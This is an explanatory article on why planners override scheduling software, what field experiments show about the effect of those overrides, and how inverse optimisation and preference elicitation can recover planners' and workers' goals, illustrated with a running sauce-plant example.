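There is much less of this evidence from factories. Azani and colleagues found 59,404 publications on production planning since 2000, of which 856 discussed the role of people. They screened these for work on how planners and software interact, followed up citations, and ended up with 24 studies. They classify nine of the 24 as conceptual and only one as a field experiment. Their screening relied on particular words in titles, so they may have missed some studies, but they seem unlikely to have missed many.

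Fransoo and Wiers (2008) studied material requirements planning, in which software calculates what materials a plant needs and when. They argued that planners make large adjustments mainly because the software lacks necessary information, particularly in complex tasks.

A factory case by Eriksson and colleagues (2022) fits this account. According to the summary in *APEX* (Grumbach and Görlitz, 2026), the planning system updated once a day and fell behind events on the shop floor, and employees repeatedly overrode its plans. Low trust and organisational difficulties also affected how people used it. More current data would presumably have prevented some of these overrides without any change to the objective. Grumbach and Görlitz work for a company that develops scheduling software, so they have an interest in the shortcomings of older systems, but they are reporting someone else's case.

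Other factory research points to mistakes. Azani and colleagues cite Zoryk-Schalla and colleagues (2004), who found that overconfidence affects planners' decisions when their intuition conflicts with the software's solution. Azani and colleagues also describe a "lead-time updating trap", which Haeussler and colleagues (2021) examined in a laboratory. In this trap, suppliers who fear penalties for late delivery keep updating their lead times (the time between placing an order and receiving the goods), which leads to overproduction, excess stock and a vicious circle of further interventions.

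At the sauce plant, the trap might start when the jar supplier raises its lead time from two weeks to three, and the planning software responds by ordering jars a week earlier. The early orders lengthen the supplier's queue, deliveries slow down, and the supplier raises its lead time to four weeks. Each update looks justified by the latest deliveries. The updates also recur under similar conditions, as the planner's maintenance slot does, so a regular pattern doesn't prove that an override serves a real goal. Someone also has to check whether the change improves anything.

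Software that people can correct may also stay in use longer than it should. Azani and colleagues cite a forecasting case from Fildes and Goodwin (2021) in which managers kept using a poor system because they could overwrite its suggestions. The sauce company might likewise judge its optimiser by the plans as corrected by the planner, and never learn how much of their quality comes from her changes.

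Fransoo and Wiers proposed replacing some changes to finished plans with changes to the software's settings, if planners get the feedback they need to choose the settings well. The sauce planner could set the week's available hours to 78 instead of 80 and stop trimming each plan by hand. The two hours would then stay free even while she was on holiday. But the log would no longer show an override, and a later manager might take the 78 for an error unless the planner had written down her reason.

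Changing the planning model itself has usually required a specialist. Grumbach and Görlitz tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could act as an intermediary between planners and the model. They gave it eight requests to add rules, change plans or objectives, and compare scenarios for a small synthetic factory, and repeated each request three times. It made the requested changes in all 24 sessions, and the results passed independent checks. In a separate test, a coding agent added a new objective or hard constraint to the software, and all six versions passed. Such agents could make it quicker to turn a recurring override into a term in the formula. However, they started from clear requests, so the tests don't show whether they could work out why a planner keeps changing the plan.

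*When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) comes closer to that question. It combines interviews with data on almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. Bakers deliberately overruled the software's forecasts, partly because they could see, smell or otherwise sense things on the spot that the system did not take into account. They also acted on motives that run against economic efficiency but are central to their craft.

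The first reason is missing information and the second is a missing goal. Both might have looked like errors in the forecasting records alone, but the interviews distinguished them. For example, a baker who makes a slow-selling rye loaf because they think a proper bakery ought to have one will look wasteful in any comparison of forecasts with sales. An interview can establish that motive, but the company may not share the baker's goal, and the owner may still decide that customers who want rye bread should order it in advance.

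### Experiments on whether overrides help

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha ran an experiment with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Within that average, overrides raised profitability for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered it for mature and declining products. This is probably because the tool has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know that garages have started asking for it. The merchant has less to add for a part that has sold steadily for ten years. A company could therefore give merchants the final say on new parts only.

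Evidence from another large retailer fits this pattern. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model selectively when historical data were limited or uncertainty was high. Overrides influenced by stakeholder pressure or misaligned incentives did harm.

People also overrule software on prices. At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms price most products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments there to measure how these interventions affected the company's commercial performance. The experiment on car parts also measured the company's own results.

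In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used an experiment to test software that anticipates overrides. They studied the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where an algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. They found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by choosing a larger box. This took more time and, as Sun and colleagues note, raised material and environmental costs.

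The study distinguishes two kinds of departure from the algorithm's instructions. In an information deviation, the worker finds a better solution by using something the algorithm doesn't have, such as the knowledge that a jacket will fold smaller than its listed size. In a complexity deviation, the worker cannot or will not carry out the instruction exactly. For example, an algorithm may find a way to fit nine odd-shaped items into a box with almost no spare room, but packing them that way by hand may be very frustrating.

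The researchers built an algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages beforehand. For two weeks in August and September 2018, Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the old one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

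These results show that the new instructions save time, but not that each worker's departure from the instructions was a good idea. The experiment compared two algorithms and did not randomly allow or forbid departures. The drop in switching also doesn't show that packages use less cardboard. If the new algorithm prescribes a roomier box from the start, the worker has no reason to switch, but the package uses as much cardboard as before. Software can reduce overrides by prescribing what workers would have chosen anyway, whether or not their choice was right.

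Complexity deviations also make it hard to separate a goal from a mistake. A worker who takes a larger box has made an error if the only goal is to fill the box well. But the original algorithm focused on using the box's volume and did not account for how people would carry out its instructions, so the worker's difficulty revealed a factor that the formula had left out. Alibaba gained from including this factor, and WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. The workers may have gained an easier task, but shorter packing times could also lead a manager to expect more packages per shift, which neither figure measures.

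### When the yardstick leaves someone out

A randomised experiment can establish what an override does, but the company first has to decide which effects to measure. Suppose the sauce company tosses its coin for a year. The formula's cost averages €1,990 in weeks when the planner's changes go ahead and €1,900 when the coin blocks them, so by this measure she wastes €90 a week. Suppose the company also counts the evenings when the shift has to stay late at less than a day's notice, and finds one a week with her changes and four without. Her changes then spare the workers three disrupted evenings a week, at a cost of €30 each.

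The override log could not have supplied that rate, because it doesn't record what would have happened without her. But the experiment can't determine whether €30 is too much for an evening, because that depends on how the plant weighs finance's interests against the workers', and finance and the shift may well disagree about it.

The same limit applies to the experiment on car parts. If a merchant kept a declining part in stock for the few customers who still drive the car it fits, the override would lower profitability and count against the merchant, although those customers would be better off. Similarly, pressure from a customer or a sales team for extra stock may make a forecast less accurate. That pressure may be selfish, or it may be the only way the customer's interest enters the decision, and measures of profit or accuracy don't distinguish between the two.

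*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan and colleagues, 2022) measured what it cost a retailer to give workers' interests more weight. The experiment ran for nine months from November 2015 in 28 stores of the clothing retailer Gap around San Francisco and Chicago. Treatment stores changed their scheduling to make employees' hours more consistent, predictable and adequate, and to give employees more control over them. Earlier research had linked these features to workers' well-being.

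The changes did not hurt the stores on any reported measure. Productivity rose by 5.1%, because sales rose by 3.3% and labour use fell by 1.8%. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the gains to greater effort and less lateness among workers. The stores changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Gap, Equitable Growth and several foundations helped fund the study.

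This is also the closest to a measured case of scheduling that pursued its target at the expense of other goals. There seems to be no well-documented case of factory production software meeting its target while harming an unlisted goal, perhaps because plants have no record of harm to goals they don't track. In shops, the target was labour cost, which retailers trim by changing schedules at short notice, according to Equitable Growth. Its *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* argues that such scheduling systems appear to save money on labour but have hidden costs that reduce profit.

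In the Gap experiment, the stores with steadier schedules sold more and used less labour, so the new practice was better on both measures. The old schedules may have looked cheap when managers drew them up but ended up costing more when people arrived late or could not work their assigned hours. A formula that scores only the planned hours would miss that extra cost. The experiment tested a package of management practices rather than a change to an optimiser, so it can't show how much of the loss came from software.

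The gains were uneven across workers. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reports that hours increased only for one group of experienced part-time staff, and that more of them stayed in their jobs. Kesavan thought managers had kept schedules stable by relying on their most experienced people, and that this probably explained the better performance. If the fall in labour use was a fall in hours worked, other employees must have worked fewer hours in total. Some may have welcomed that, but for a part-timer who needs the income, a predictable schedule with fewer shifts could be a loss that the store's productivity figure doesn't capture.

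HuffPost reports that Gap told *The New York Times* it had not committed to scheduling changes like those in the study. Although the experiment had measured a benefit to the stores, the company still decided whether to change the schedules, and the workers had no vote.

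## Learning goals from the past decisions of expert planners

An override log records only the decisions a planner changed. The plans she draws up herself contain more evidence, because in each one she decides how much stock to hold and whose order to delay. If the sauce plant has kept two years of these plans, an analyst could look for the weights that would make them the best plans available at the time. This method, called inverse optimisation, estimates the objective a decision-maker appears to pursue from the decisions they made under known constraints.

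Planners can list their goals more easily than they can weigh them, so the goals can come from an interview and the weights can be inferred from old plans. Researchers began to study this kind of inference in the early 1990s, at first looking for weights that would make a single observed decision exactly optimal. Later methods use many decisions and accept that some are imperfect. Dixit and colleagues cite uses such as inferring investors' attitudes to risk and the weights clinicians give to competing goals in radiotherapy.

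### Two weeks of plans and one unknown weight

The analyst starts with the constraints, such as the hours available and the rule that the line fills one sauce at a time. These determine which plans the planner could have chosen each week. The analyst then lists the candidate goals and gives each a formula that scores any plan, so that only the goals' weights are unknown.

Suppose the sauce plant has two candidate goals, low stock and few late pallets, and the analyst has records for two weeks.

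| Week | Possible plan | Stock (pallet-days) | Lateness (pallet-days) | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low stock | 100 | 40 | |
| 1 | Medium stock | 160 | 20 | Yes |
| 1 | High stock | 300 | 0 | |
| 2 | Low stock | 120 | 20 | |
| 2 | High stock | 200 | 10 | Yes |

The analyst fixes the weight of stock at 1 and looks for $r$, the weight of lateness. A plan's score is its stock plus $r$ times its lateness, and lower is better. In week 1 the planner's choice scores $160+20r$. The low-stock plan scores $100+40r$, so her choice is at least as good if $r$ is 3 or more. The high-stock plan scores 300, so her choice is at least as good as that plan if $r$ is 7 or less. Her choice is therefore consistent with any $r$ from 3 to 7.

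In week 2 her choice scores $200+10r$ and the alternative scores $120+20r$, so $r$ would have to be at least 8. No single weight explains both weeks. The method therefore measures how far each choice falls short of the best plan under a given set of weights. This shortfall is the suboptimality loss:

$$\ell_i(w)=\sum_k w_k f_k(x_i)\;-\;\min_{x\in S_i}\sum_k w_k f_k(x)$$

Here $x_i$ is the plan the planner chose in week $i$, $S_i$ is the set of plans possible that week, $f_k(x)$ is the result of plan $x$ on goal $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that goal. The loss is zero if the planner's choice was the best available and positive otherwise.

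The analyst picks the weights with the smallest total loss. At $r=7$, the planner's choice in week 1 ties for best, so its loss is 0. In week 2, her choice scores 270 and the best plan scores 260, so the loss is 10. Every other value of $r$ gives a larger total loss, so the estimate is 7. The analyst fixes the weight of stock at 1 to rule out the useless answer of setting both weights to zero, which would give every plan a score of zero and every choice a loss of zero.

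A real plant has too many possible plans to list, so the software starts with a short list of alternatives and adds to it as needed. First it finds the weights with the smallest loss against the plans on the list. Then it runs the ordinary planning optimiser with those weights to check whether any possible plan beats the planner's choice by more than the loss already recorded. If one does, the software adds it to the list and fits the weights again. This is called a cutting-plane method because each new plan adds a condition that cuts away some of the remaining solutions to the fitting problem.

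For the sauce plant, a search that starts with a weight of 1 for lateness takes three rounds.

| Round | Weight of lateness | Plans that join the list | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Low stock in week 1 and in week 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | High stock in week 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | None | 7 |

After round 1, a weight of 8 looks perfect because the list doesn't yet include the high-stock plan for week 1. Round 2 adds that plan, which beats the planner's choice by 20 points, and the weight falls to 7.

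Dixit and colleagues fit the weights by comparing the scores of the predicted and actual plans. Comparing the plans themselves, for example by counting the pallets that the two plans put on different days, would require the software to search for weights and solve every past planning problem at once, which soon becomes too slow. The drawback of comparing scores is that two very different plans can score almost the same, so a small loss doesn't guarantee that the software will produce plans like the planner's.

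### Copying decisions and inferring rewards

An analyst could instead train software to copy the planner directly, which is called imitation learning. The software learns which decision she makes in each situation, but not what she is trying to achieve. At the sauce plant, it might learn that she runs tomato first on Mondays when stock is low. If the company buys a second line, that rule doesn't cover how to use it. With an estimated objective, the analyst can add the second line to the constraints and rerun the optimiser.

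*Hierarchical Decision Making with Structured Policies* (2026) treats imitation learning as less suitable than inverse optimisation when there are few expert examples. Inverse optimisation needs fewer examples because the constraints already describe what is possible, so past plans are needed only to estimate the weights.

Copying can still work well for some scheduling tasks. In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) trained software to choose the next task as an expert would. Their method compares each task the expert chose with every task the expert passed over at that moment. If the sauce planner starts mustard when tomato and peanut are also waiting, the software learns that mustard ranked above both, but not how tomato and peanut compare. From many such comparisons, it learns which features of a task, such as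 its deadline, make an expert choose it.

Gombolay and colleagues trained software on 15 example schedules for artificial scheduling problems, and it picked the correct action up to 95% of the time. It still learned the simulated expert's approach well when that expert chose wrongly in up to 20% of cases. They also tested a version on a hospital labour ward, where nurses and doctors accepted 90% of its high-quality recommendations. These results show that software can learn to schedule like an expert, but the learned rule doesn't give each goal a weight that a manager could inspect or dispute.

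Inverse reinforcement learning, like inverse optimisation, looks for goals. It observes someone's actions and infers a reward function that would explain them. Inverse optimisation describes the problem as choosing a whole plan at once under a set of constraints, while inverse reinforcement learning describes it as a chain of states and actions. Dixit and colleagues consider the second description better for processes that are hard to model in detail, such as flying a helicopter in changing weather.

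Gombolay and colleagues explain why inverse reinforcement learning suits scheduling badly. The classic algorithm solves the whole decision problem repeatedly, but with hundreds of tasks there are too many states to handle. It also needs a model of how each action changes the situation. In a schedule, what can happen next often depends on a long history of earlier actions, which the standard description of the problem leaves out. Even so, most of the theory about inferring goals from imperfect people comes from inverse reinforcement learning, and much of its reasoning applies to old production plans too.

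### Seven goals at a Dow plant

The plant that Dixit and colleagues studied makes eight products on one production unit, in the same order every cycle. The planners decide how many batches of each product to make before moving to the next. The company supplied 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. The researchers split these plans at random five times, each time fitting the weights to 50 plans and testing them on the other 20.

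After interviewing a planner, they settled on seven candidate goals. The first was to keep the cost of holding stock low. Four more penalised stock below or above a preferred range at the start or end of a product's run. The last two penalised idle time at the plant and production cycles of unusual length.

The researchers compared a model with only the holding cost, a model that added the four stock penalties, and a model with all seven goals. The holding cost was the only goal with a directly known price, so a modeller with no other information would probably start with it. The model with only this cost kept stock much lower than the planners did. Its predictions of stock levels on the test plans were the least accurate of the three, and the seven-goal model's were the most accurate.

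In the seven-goal model, the holding cost received a weight of zero, and the penalties for too little stock were far larger than those for too much. The zero weight means that the preferred ranges explained the plans well enough without a separate holding cost, not that the planners regard stock as free. The penalties for too much stock cover some of the same concern, and the fitting method includes a small penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to remove goals that add little.

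Dixit and colleagues turned their results into 11 hypotheses and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine.

| Hypothesis about the planners | Expert's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. They do not directly consider the cost of holding stock | True |
| 2. They think too little stock is worse than too much | True |
| 3. They care more about stock at the end of a run than at the start | False |
| 4. They want cycles of consistent length | True |
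| 5. They strongly want to avoid idle time | True |
| 6. They carefully balance idle time against stock targets | False |
| 7. They optimise the near future more carefully than later periods | True |
| 8. They try hardest to avoid low stock in the early periods | True |
| 9. They care more about consistent cycles in later periods | True |
| 10. They care more about stock at the start of a run than at the end | True |
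| 11. They focus on some products more than others | True |

Hypothesis 3 came from a model that used the same weights for all 200 periods. The expert said planners look at both ends of a run, and that if anything the start deserves more attention, because they can still change the plan before the run ends. The researchers then divided the horizon into four blocks of 50 periods and let the weights differ between blocks. This reversed the order, giving low stock at the start of a run a larger weight than low stock at the end, especially in the early blocks. This result became hypothesis 10.

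The reversal shows how restricting the form of the objective can produce a wrong answer that looks certain. The plant revises its plans regularly, so only the first few periods of each plan are carried out as written. A single set of weights must fit both these firm decisions and the later, provisional ones, which are based on forecasts that will change. Planners concentrate on current orders in the early periods and let the cycle length vary, but they keep cycles regular in later periods to prepare for uncertain demand, a shift the first model could not represent.

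Hypothesis 6 failed for a different reason. The estimated penalty for idle time was about the same as the penalty for irregular cycles and smaller than those for low stock, which suggested that planners would accept a gap in production to keep stock on target. The expert said planners almost never do this on purpose. But the old plans contained a few short gaps, and a very high penalty would have made those plans look like serious mistakes. The researchers don't know what caused the gaps. If an outside event forced them, the model wrongly treated them as the planners' choice.

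The same problem could easily arise at the sauce plant. In week 1, the planner passed over the high-stock plan that would have prevented all lateness, which implied that she weighted lateness at most seven times as heavily as stock. But suppose a late delivery of jars had made that plan impossible, and nobody recorded the delay. Her choice would then set no upper limit, and she might care 20 times as much about lateness as about stock. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that such mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for the inference in some cases. Asking the planner why she passed over a plan may be the quickest way to find these mistakes.

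### How much the Dow results support

The expert confirmed nine of the 11 hypotheses, but the hypotheses aren't independent. Hypothesis 10 is the reverse of hypothesis 3, so the expert had in effect already confirmed it by rejecting hypothesis 3. Most production managers would have guessed several of the others, such as the desire to avoid running short. The expert also heard each hypothesis as a statement to judge, which may have invited agreement. The two rejections are more persuasive than the total, because they show that the expert was willing to disagree and that the weights were specific enough to be wrong.

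Tests on the 20 held-out plans provide separate evidence that the weights predict what planners do, but they may overstate the accuracy somewhat. Regular revisions of a long plan normally cover overlapping periods. If these plans did, a random split would put near-copies of some training plans into the test set. Training on earlier plans and testing on later ones would be stricter.

The last model let the weights differ by product as well as by time. Its predictions were better still, but it may contain as many as 224 weights (seven goals, four blocks and eight products), estimated from only 50 plans. The expert agreed that some products matter more, because profit margins and customers' priorities differ, but Dixit and colleagues never learned whether the model had identified the right products. They point out that a high penalty for low stock could also mean that the company's forecasts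 for that product are always too low. At the sauce plant, where the supermarket's forecasts for mustard run low, someone using the same method might wrongly infer that the planner considers mustard especially important.

The study compared predicted plans with the planners' plans, but didn't measure whether using the estimated objective would have made the plant earn more, deliver more reliably or treat anyone better. Still, if a model plans much as the planners do and its weights are visible, a company has something specific to discuss.

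### Tests where the true objective is known

Nobody knows the true weights at Dow, so the error in the estimates can't be measured. Artificial data solve this problem. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani and colleagues wrote the planner's objective themselves, used it to generate decisions, and then tried to recover it from those decisions alone.

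Their method can also learn rules that a planner usually follows but will break for a large enough gain. The analyst writes each candidate rule as a logical statement, such as "use the second machine only if the first is busy". The software then estimates a reward for following the rule. A reward near zero suggests that the planner doesn't use the rule, and a very large reward makes the rule close to a constraint.

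In the production test, an artificial planner allocates 15 products to three facilities over 30 days. The planner maximises total return but never makes more than five products at any facility. The analyst doesn't know the planner's goal or limit. The candidate goals are to maximise total return, to prefer products with a high return per unit, and to prefer products the facility can make quickly. The candidate rules limit the number of products at each facility to a maximum of between one and 15.

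With the rules included and 500 training cases, the error on new cases fell below 0.005. This error is the sum of the differences between the predicted and actual production times, divided by the total time available, so it amounts to less than half a day out of 90 facility-days. The method gave total return a weight of 48.8 and each of the other two goals a weight of 1. It also gave the five-product rule a very large weight at every facility.

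Without the rules, all three goals received a weight of 1. This was probably the lowest weight the fitting method allowed, since the two goals the planner ignored also received 1 in the successful run. Because the model could not represent the limit of five products, it could always find a more profitable plan with more products, so any large weight on total return made the planner's choices look poor. Small weights kept the loss low but did not show what the planner wanted.

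An analyst who didn't know the truth might easily accept this answer, because three equal weights look like a reasonable description of a balanced planner. The weights don't show that a rule is missing, but the prediction error does. That error was large when the planner's limit was low enough to change the plans substantially, while the model with rules stayed accurate for every limit. Poor predictions on held-out plans are therefore a useful sign that the candidate list is incomplete. Good predictions are weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a missing goal may not have affected the plans on record.

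The test favoured the method in other ways. The artificial planner always found the best plan, the rule was among the candidates, and the sauce plant would need almost ten years of weekly plans to supply 500 training cases.

### Rules in work schedules and delivery routes

In Holani and colleagues' second artificial test, a planner assigns five workers to ten time periods a day. The planner wants low labour costs and a certain pattern of production over the day. One worker prefers not to work in the last five periods, and the planner honours this preference only on days that need 25 or fewer assignments. The analyst knows the labour costs and that some workers dislike late periods, but not which workers or when the planner honours their preference.

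The method recovered the general pattern, including how the planner's regard for the worker's wish depended on demand, although the estimated values didn't match exactly. On average, the planner's schedules scored within 0.11% of the best schedule under the estimated objective, but the predicted assignments differed from the real ones by 5.54%. This gap shows the drawback of comparing scores, since a schedule with almost the same score may still give the worker an evening shift that the original didn't.

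The third test used real decisions, taken from records Amazon had released of its delivery drivers' routes in several American cities. Holani and colleagues used 6,112 routes for training and 3,072 for testing. Drivers tend to finish all the stops in one zone before going to the next, and to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting another, rather than simply minimising travel time.

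The researchers predicted the test routes with and without two rules that reward drivers for staying within a group of zones. Amazon's score measures how much a predicted route differs from the real one, so a lower score is better.

| What the model used | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance between zones | 0.0633 |
| A learned cost for each pair of zones | 0.0571 |
| Distance and two grouping rules | 0.0573 |
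| Learned costs and two grouping rules | 0.0533 |

Two rules that anyone can read predicted routes about as well as a separate learned cost for every pair of zones, and combining the rules with the costs worked best. Learned costs alone also produced routes of the wrong shape, which crossed between the larger groups of zones 24% to 32% more often than the drivers did. Routes from the models with rules came within 4% of the drivers' number of crossings. A third level of grouping made the predictions slightly worse, so adding candidate rules doesn't always help.

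The drivers' routes are better evidence than the artificial planner that people follow unwritten rules, because nobody designed the drivers' behaviour to suit the method. The routes don't show why drivers work zone by zone. Doing so may make parcels easier to find in the van or make parking easier, or it may be a habit that wastes fuel. A method scores well for predicting a driver's route, whether the route was good or bad.

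### Different objectives behind the same plans

Even a perfect record of past decisions may fit many objectives. The sauce planner's choice in week 1 fits every weight for lateness from 3 to 7, which matters once the software has to plan a week in which weights of 3 and 7 lead to different plans. Multiplying all the weights by ten also fits the record equally well, but this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect how any two plans compare.

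More varied data can narrow the range. If the planner faces a week in which avoiding one late pallet-day requires holding five more pallet-days of stock, her choice will show whether the weight is above or below 5. But past plans may never contain the comparison needed. Suppose every plan at the sauce plant that reduced overtime also reduced the number of setups. The data can then be used to estimate how much the two goals matter together, but not how much each matters alone. The separate weights become important if a new machine makes setups quick but leaves overtime as tiring as before.

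An analyst can keep the whole range of possible weights instead of choosing a single number. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recommends that AI systems remain uncertain about the reward rather than settle on one estimate. For the sauce plant, the software could compute one plan with a weight of 3 and another with a weight of 7. If the plans are the same, the uncertainty doesn't matter that week. If they differ, the planner can choose between them, and her choice narrows the range. Dragan adds that this uncertainty doesn't help if the human feedback is systematically biased, because the software will still infer the wrong goals.

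### When the planner makes mistakes

The planner's choices in weeks 1 and 2 conflict, and the method resolved this by treating week 2 as a small mistake. But she may have had an unrecorded reason to avoid lateness that week, or a colleague with different priorities may have drawn up that plan, and the calculation is the same whichever explanation is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is fundamental. They describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$ and a planning method $p$ that turns it into behaviour. The method includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$:

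$$p(R)=\pi$$

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planning method that would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The sauce planner may want punctual deliveries and plan well, she may want late deliveries and plan so badly that they arrive on time, or she may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same plans. Watching her for longer can't show which is correct, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

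Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last two, absurd as they seem. The explanation that someone wants nothing and just behaves as she does is about as simple as possible, and simpler than a realistic account of her particular goals and weaknesses. The explanation that she wants the opposite and always errs is hardly more complicated than the truth.

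They conclude that the analyst must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because observation can't supply them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. Inverse optimisation makes the strong assumption that planners' choices are close to the best available. This seems a reasonable start for an experienced planner with ordinary goals, and it rules out the possibility that the planner wants lateness. But it doesn't settle whether a planner who keeps two weeks of spare mustard is prudent or still worried about an old shortage.

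The next question is how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does. Common models assume that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that real behaviour is much more complex than any of these models. In their later paper, they measure how wrong the inferred reward can be, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all possible behaviours in the same order and 1 is the largest difference.

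Most of their results are discouraging. Any error in the assumed discount rate (how quickly the person's concern for the future fades), however small, can make the inferred reward wrong by 0.5, which means it is almost unrelated to the true one. A small error about how actions affect the world can do the same. But for the common models, it doesn't matter if the analyst misjudges how random the person's choices are.

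In the earlier example of the tomato and mustard orders, each hour of filling earns one point and each hour of lateness loses $k$ points. Suppose a planner starts with tomato. Her choice implies that $k$ is below 0.83 if her concern fades by 5% an hour, but $k$ could be as high as 1.40 if it fades by 10% an hour. An analyst who assumes the wrong rate will misjudge how much she minds lateness.

The error here is moderate because the analyst allows only two goals and one unknown weight. Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the worst case among all reward functions, including very strange ones. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the bad results, provided that the true reward is still among them. A short list of goals from an interview is such a restriction. It prevents bizarre answers for the sauce plant, but it also causes errors when it omits something,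 as happened with the five-product rule.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny bias in behaviour can cause a very large error, but the proof has to place the bias at exactly the actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to do. Under further assumptions, they prove a limit on the average error:

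$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

The left side is the average squared distance between the estimated weights $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. On the right, $D$ measures how far the planner's real behaviour is from the assumed model, and $c$ is a positive constant that depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the weights. If a better model of the planner halves $D$, the limit on the error also halves.

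One of the assumptions is, loosely, that raising the value of an option never makes a person who prefers it switch to another. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues found simple cases where the assumption fails. But in their experiments, which used small simulated worlds, a moon-landing game and some data from real people, small errors in the model of the human didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

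Skalse and Abate object that the result also assumes a single reward function that fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They add that two sets of weights can be numerically close and still rank behaviour in opposite ways. The first objection applies to the sauce plant, where a range of weights fitted week 1 equally well. A company therefore can't rely on the optimistic theorem without checking its assumptions, but the pessimistic theorems don't show that the company's estimates are bad. None of these papers is about production planners. The hypotheses rejected at Dow suggest that the errors there were large enough to mislead, though one conversation was enough to correct them.

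Some methods are meant to outperform the expert. Gombolay and colleagues describe work by Zheng and colleagues that gives more influence to more trustworthy demonstrators, but assumes that their trustworthiness can be measured accurately. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) aims for objectives that lead to better decisions than the observed ones. To claim it had improved on the sauce planner's decisions, the company would need a measure of a good week that doesn't come from her plans. If it already had a complete measure, it could give that to the optimiser instead of learning goals from her plans.

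### The planner's priorities and other people's

Several planners drew up the plans at Dow, but Dixit and colleagues treated them as one person with one objective. Suppose one planner made the sauce plant's plan for week 1 and another made the plan for week 2. The first treats lateness as three to seven times as important as stock, and the second as at least eight times. The estimate of 7 is then at the edge of the first planner's range and outside the second's. Gombolay and colleagues mention an autopilot study in which pilots flew the same planned route differently, so the researchers learned a separate model for each pilot. A plant could do the same if it has enough plans from each planner. Managers would then need to resolve any difference between the weights, since customers presumably shouldn't wait longer because of who was on duty.

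The method also cannot detect a goal that the plant protects with a constraint. Dixit and colleagues treat the constraints as known because they represent physical limits and established business rules. At the sauce plant, one such rule sets a minimum run length, which spares the workers extra cleaning. Every recorded plan obeys this rule, so the planner never has to choose between cleaning and anything else. The estimated weight on cleaning could therefore be zero even if she cares about it a great deal. If a manager later removed the rule because cleaning had no weight, the workers would lose their only protection against extra cleaning.

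None of the seven candidate goals at Dow directly concerns the people who run the plant, although Dixit and colleagues left out other goals for confidentiality, and some of those may. But a weight only measures how much a goal influenced the planners. If the night shift has never had a way to complain about sudden changes, the goal of avoiding them will have had little influence on past plans, and the method will correctly assign it a weight near zero. Software that uses this weight will continue to plan production without accounting for the effect on the night shift, and the weight will look like evidence that expert planners approve.

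The worker in the scheduling test had more influence only on quiet days. Software that learns from that planner will reject the worker's request whenever the day needs more than about 25 assignments. When a person makes the schedule, the worker can still ask for an exception, offer to swap a shift or explain that the bus stops running at ten. The past schedules show the workload at which the planner stopped granting requests, but not whether the worker thought this was fair.

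## Studies that ask stakeholders what they want

Past plans show the priorities of the people who drew them up. The evening shift at the sauce plant has never drawn one up, so someone has to ask those workers what they want. This is called preference elicitation, and it can involve asking people to state their preferences, rank or compare options, or correct proposals. It can also cover situations that haven't happened yet, such as a week with a second filling line. But people can answer a question without having to live with the result, so an answer may be weaker evidence than a decision they made at work.

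### Four ways to ask

| Form | Example for the sauce plant | What the software learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stating weights | "How much stock would you hold to avoid one late pallet?" | The weight itself |
| Comparing pairs | "Do you prefer the three long runs or the split tomato run?" | Which weights are too high or too low |
| Setting limits | "How much lateness do you aim for, and how much would you never accept?" | A target and a constraint |
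| Correcting a plan | "What should be different in this plan?" | Which goals should improve and which may get worse |

Stated weights are the easiest kind of preference for software to use, but probably the hardest for people to give. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that people struggle to interpret weights because a weight's effect also depends on the scales and units of the goals.

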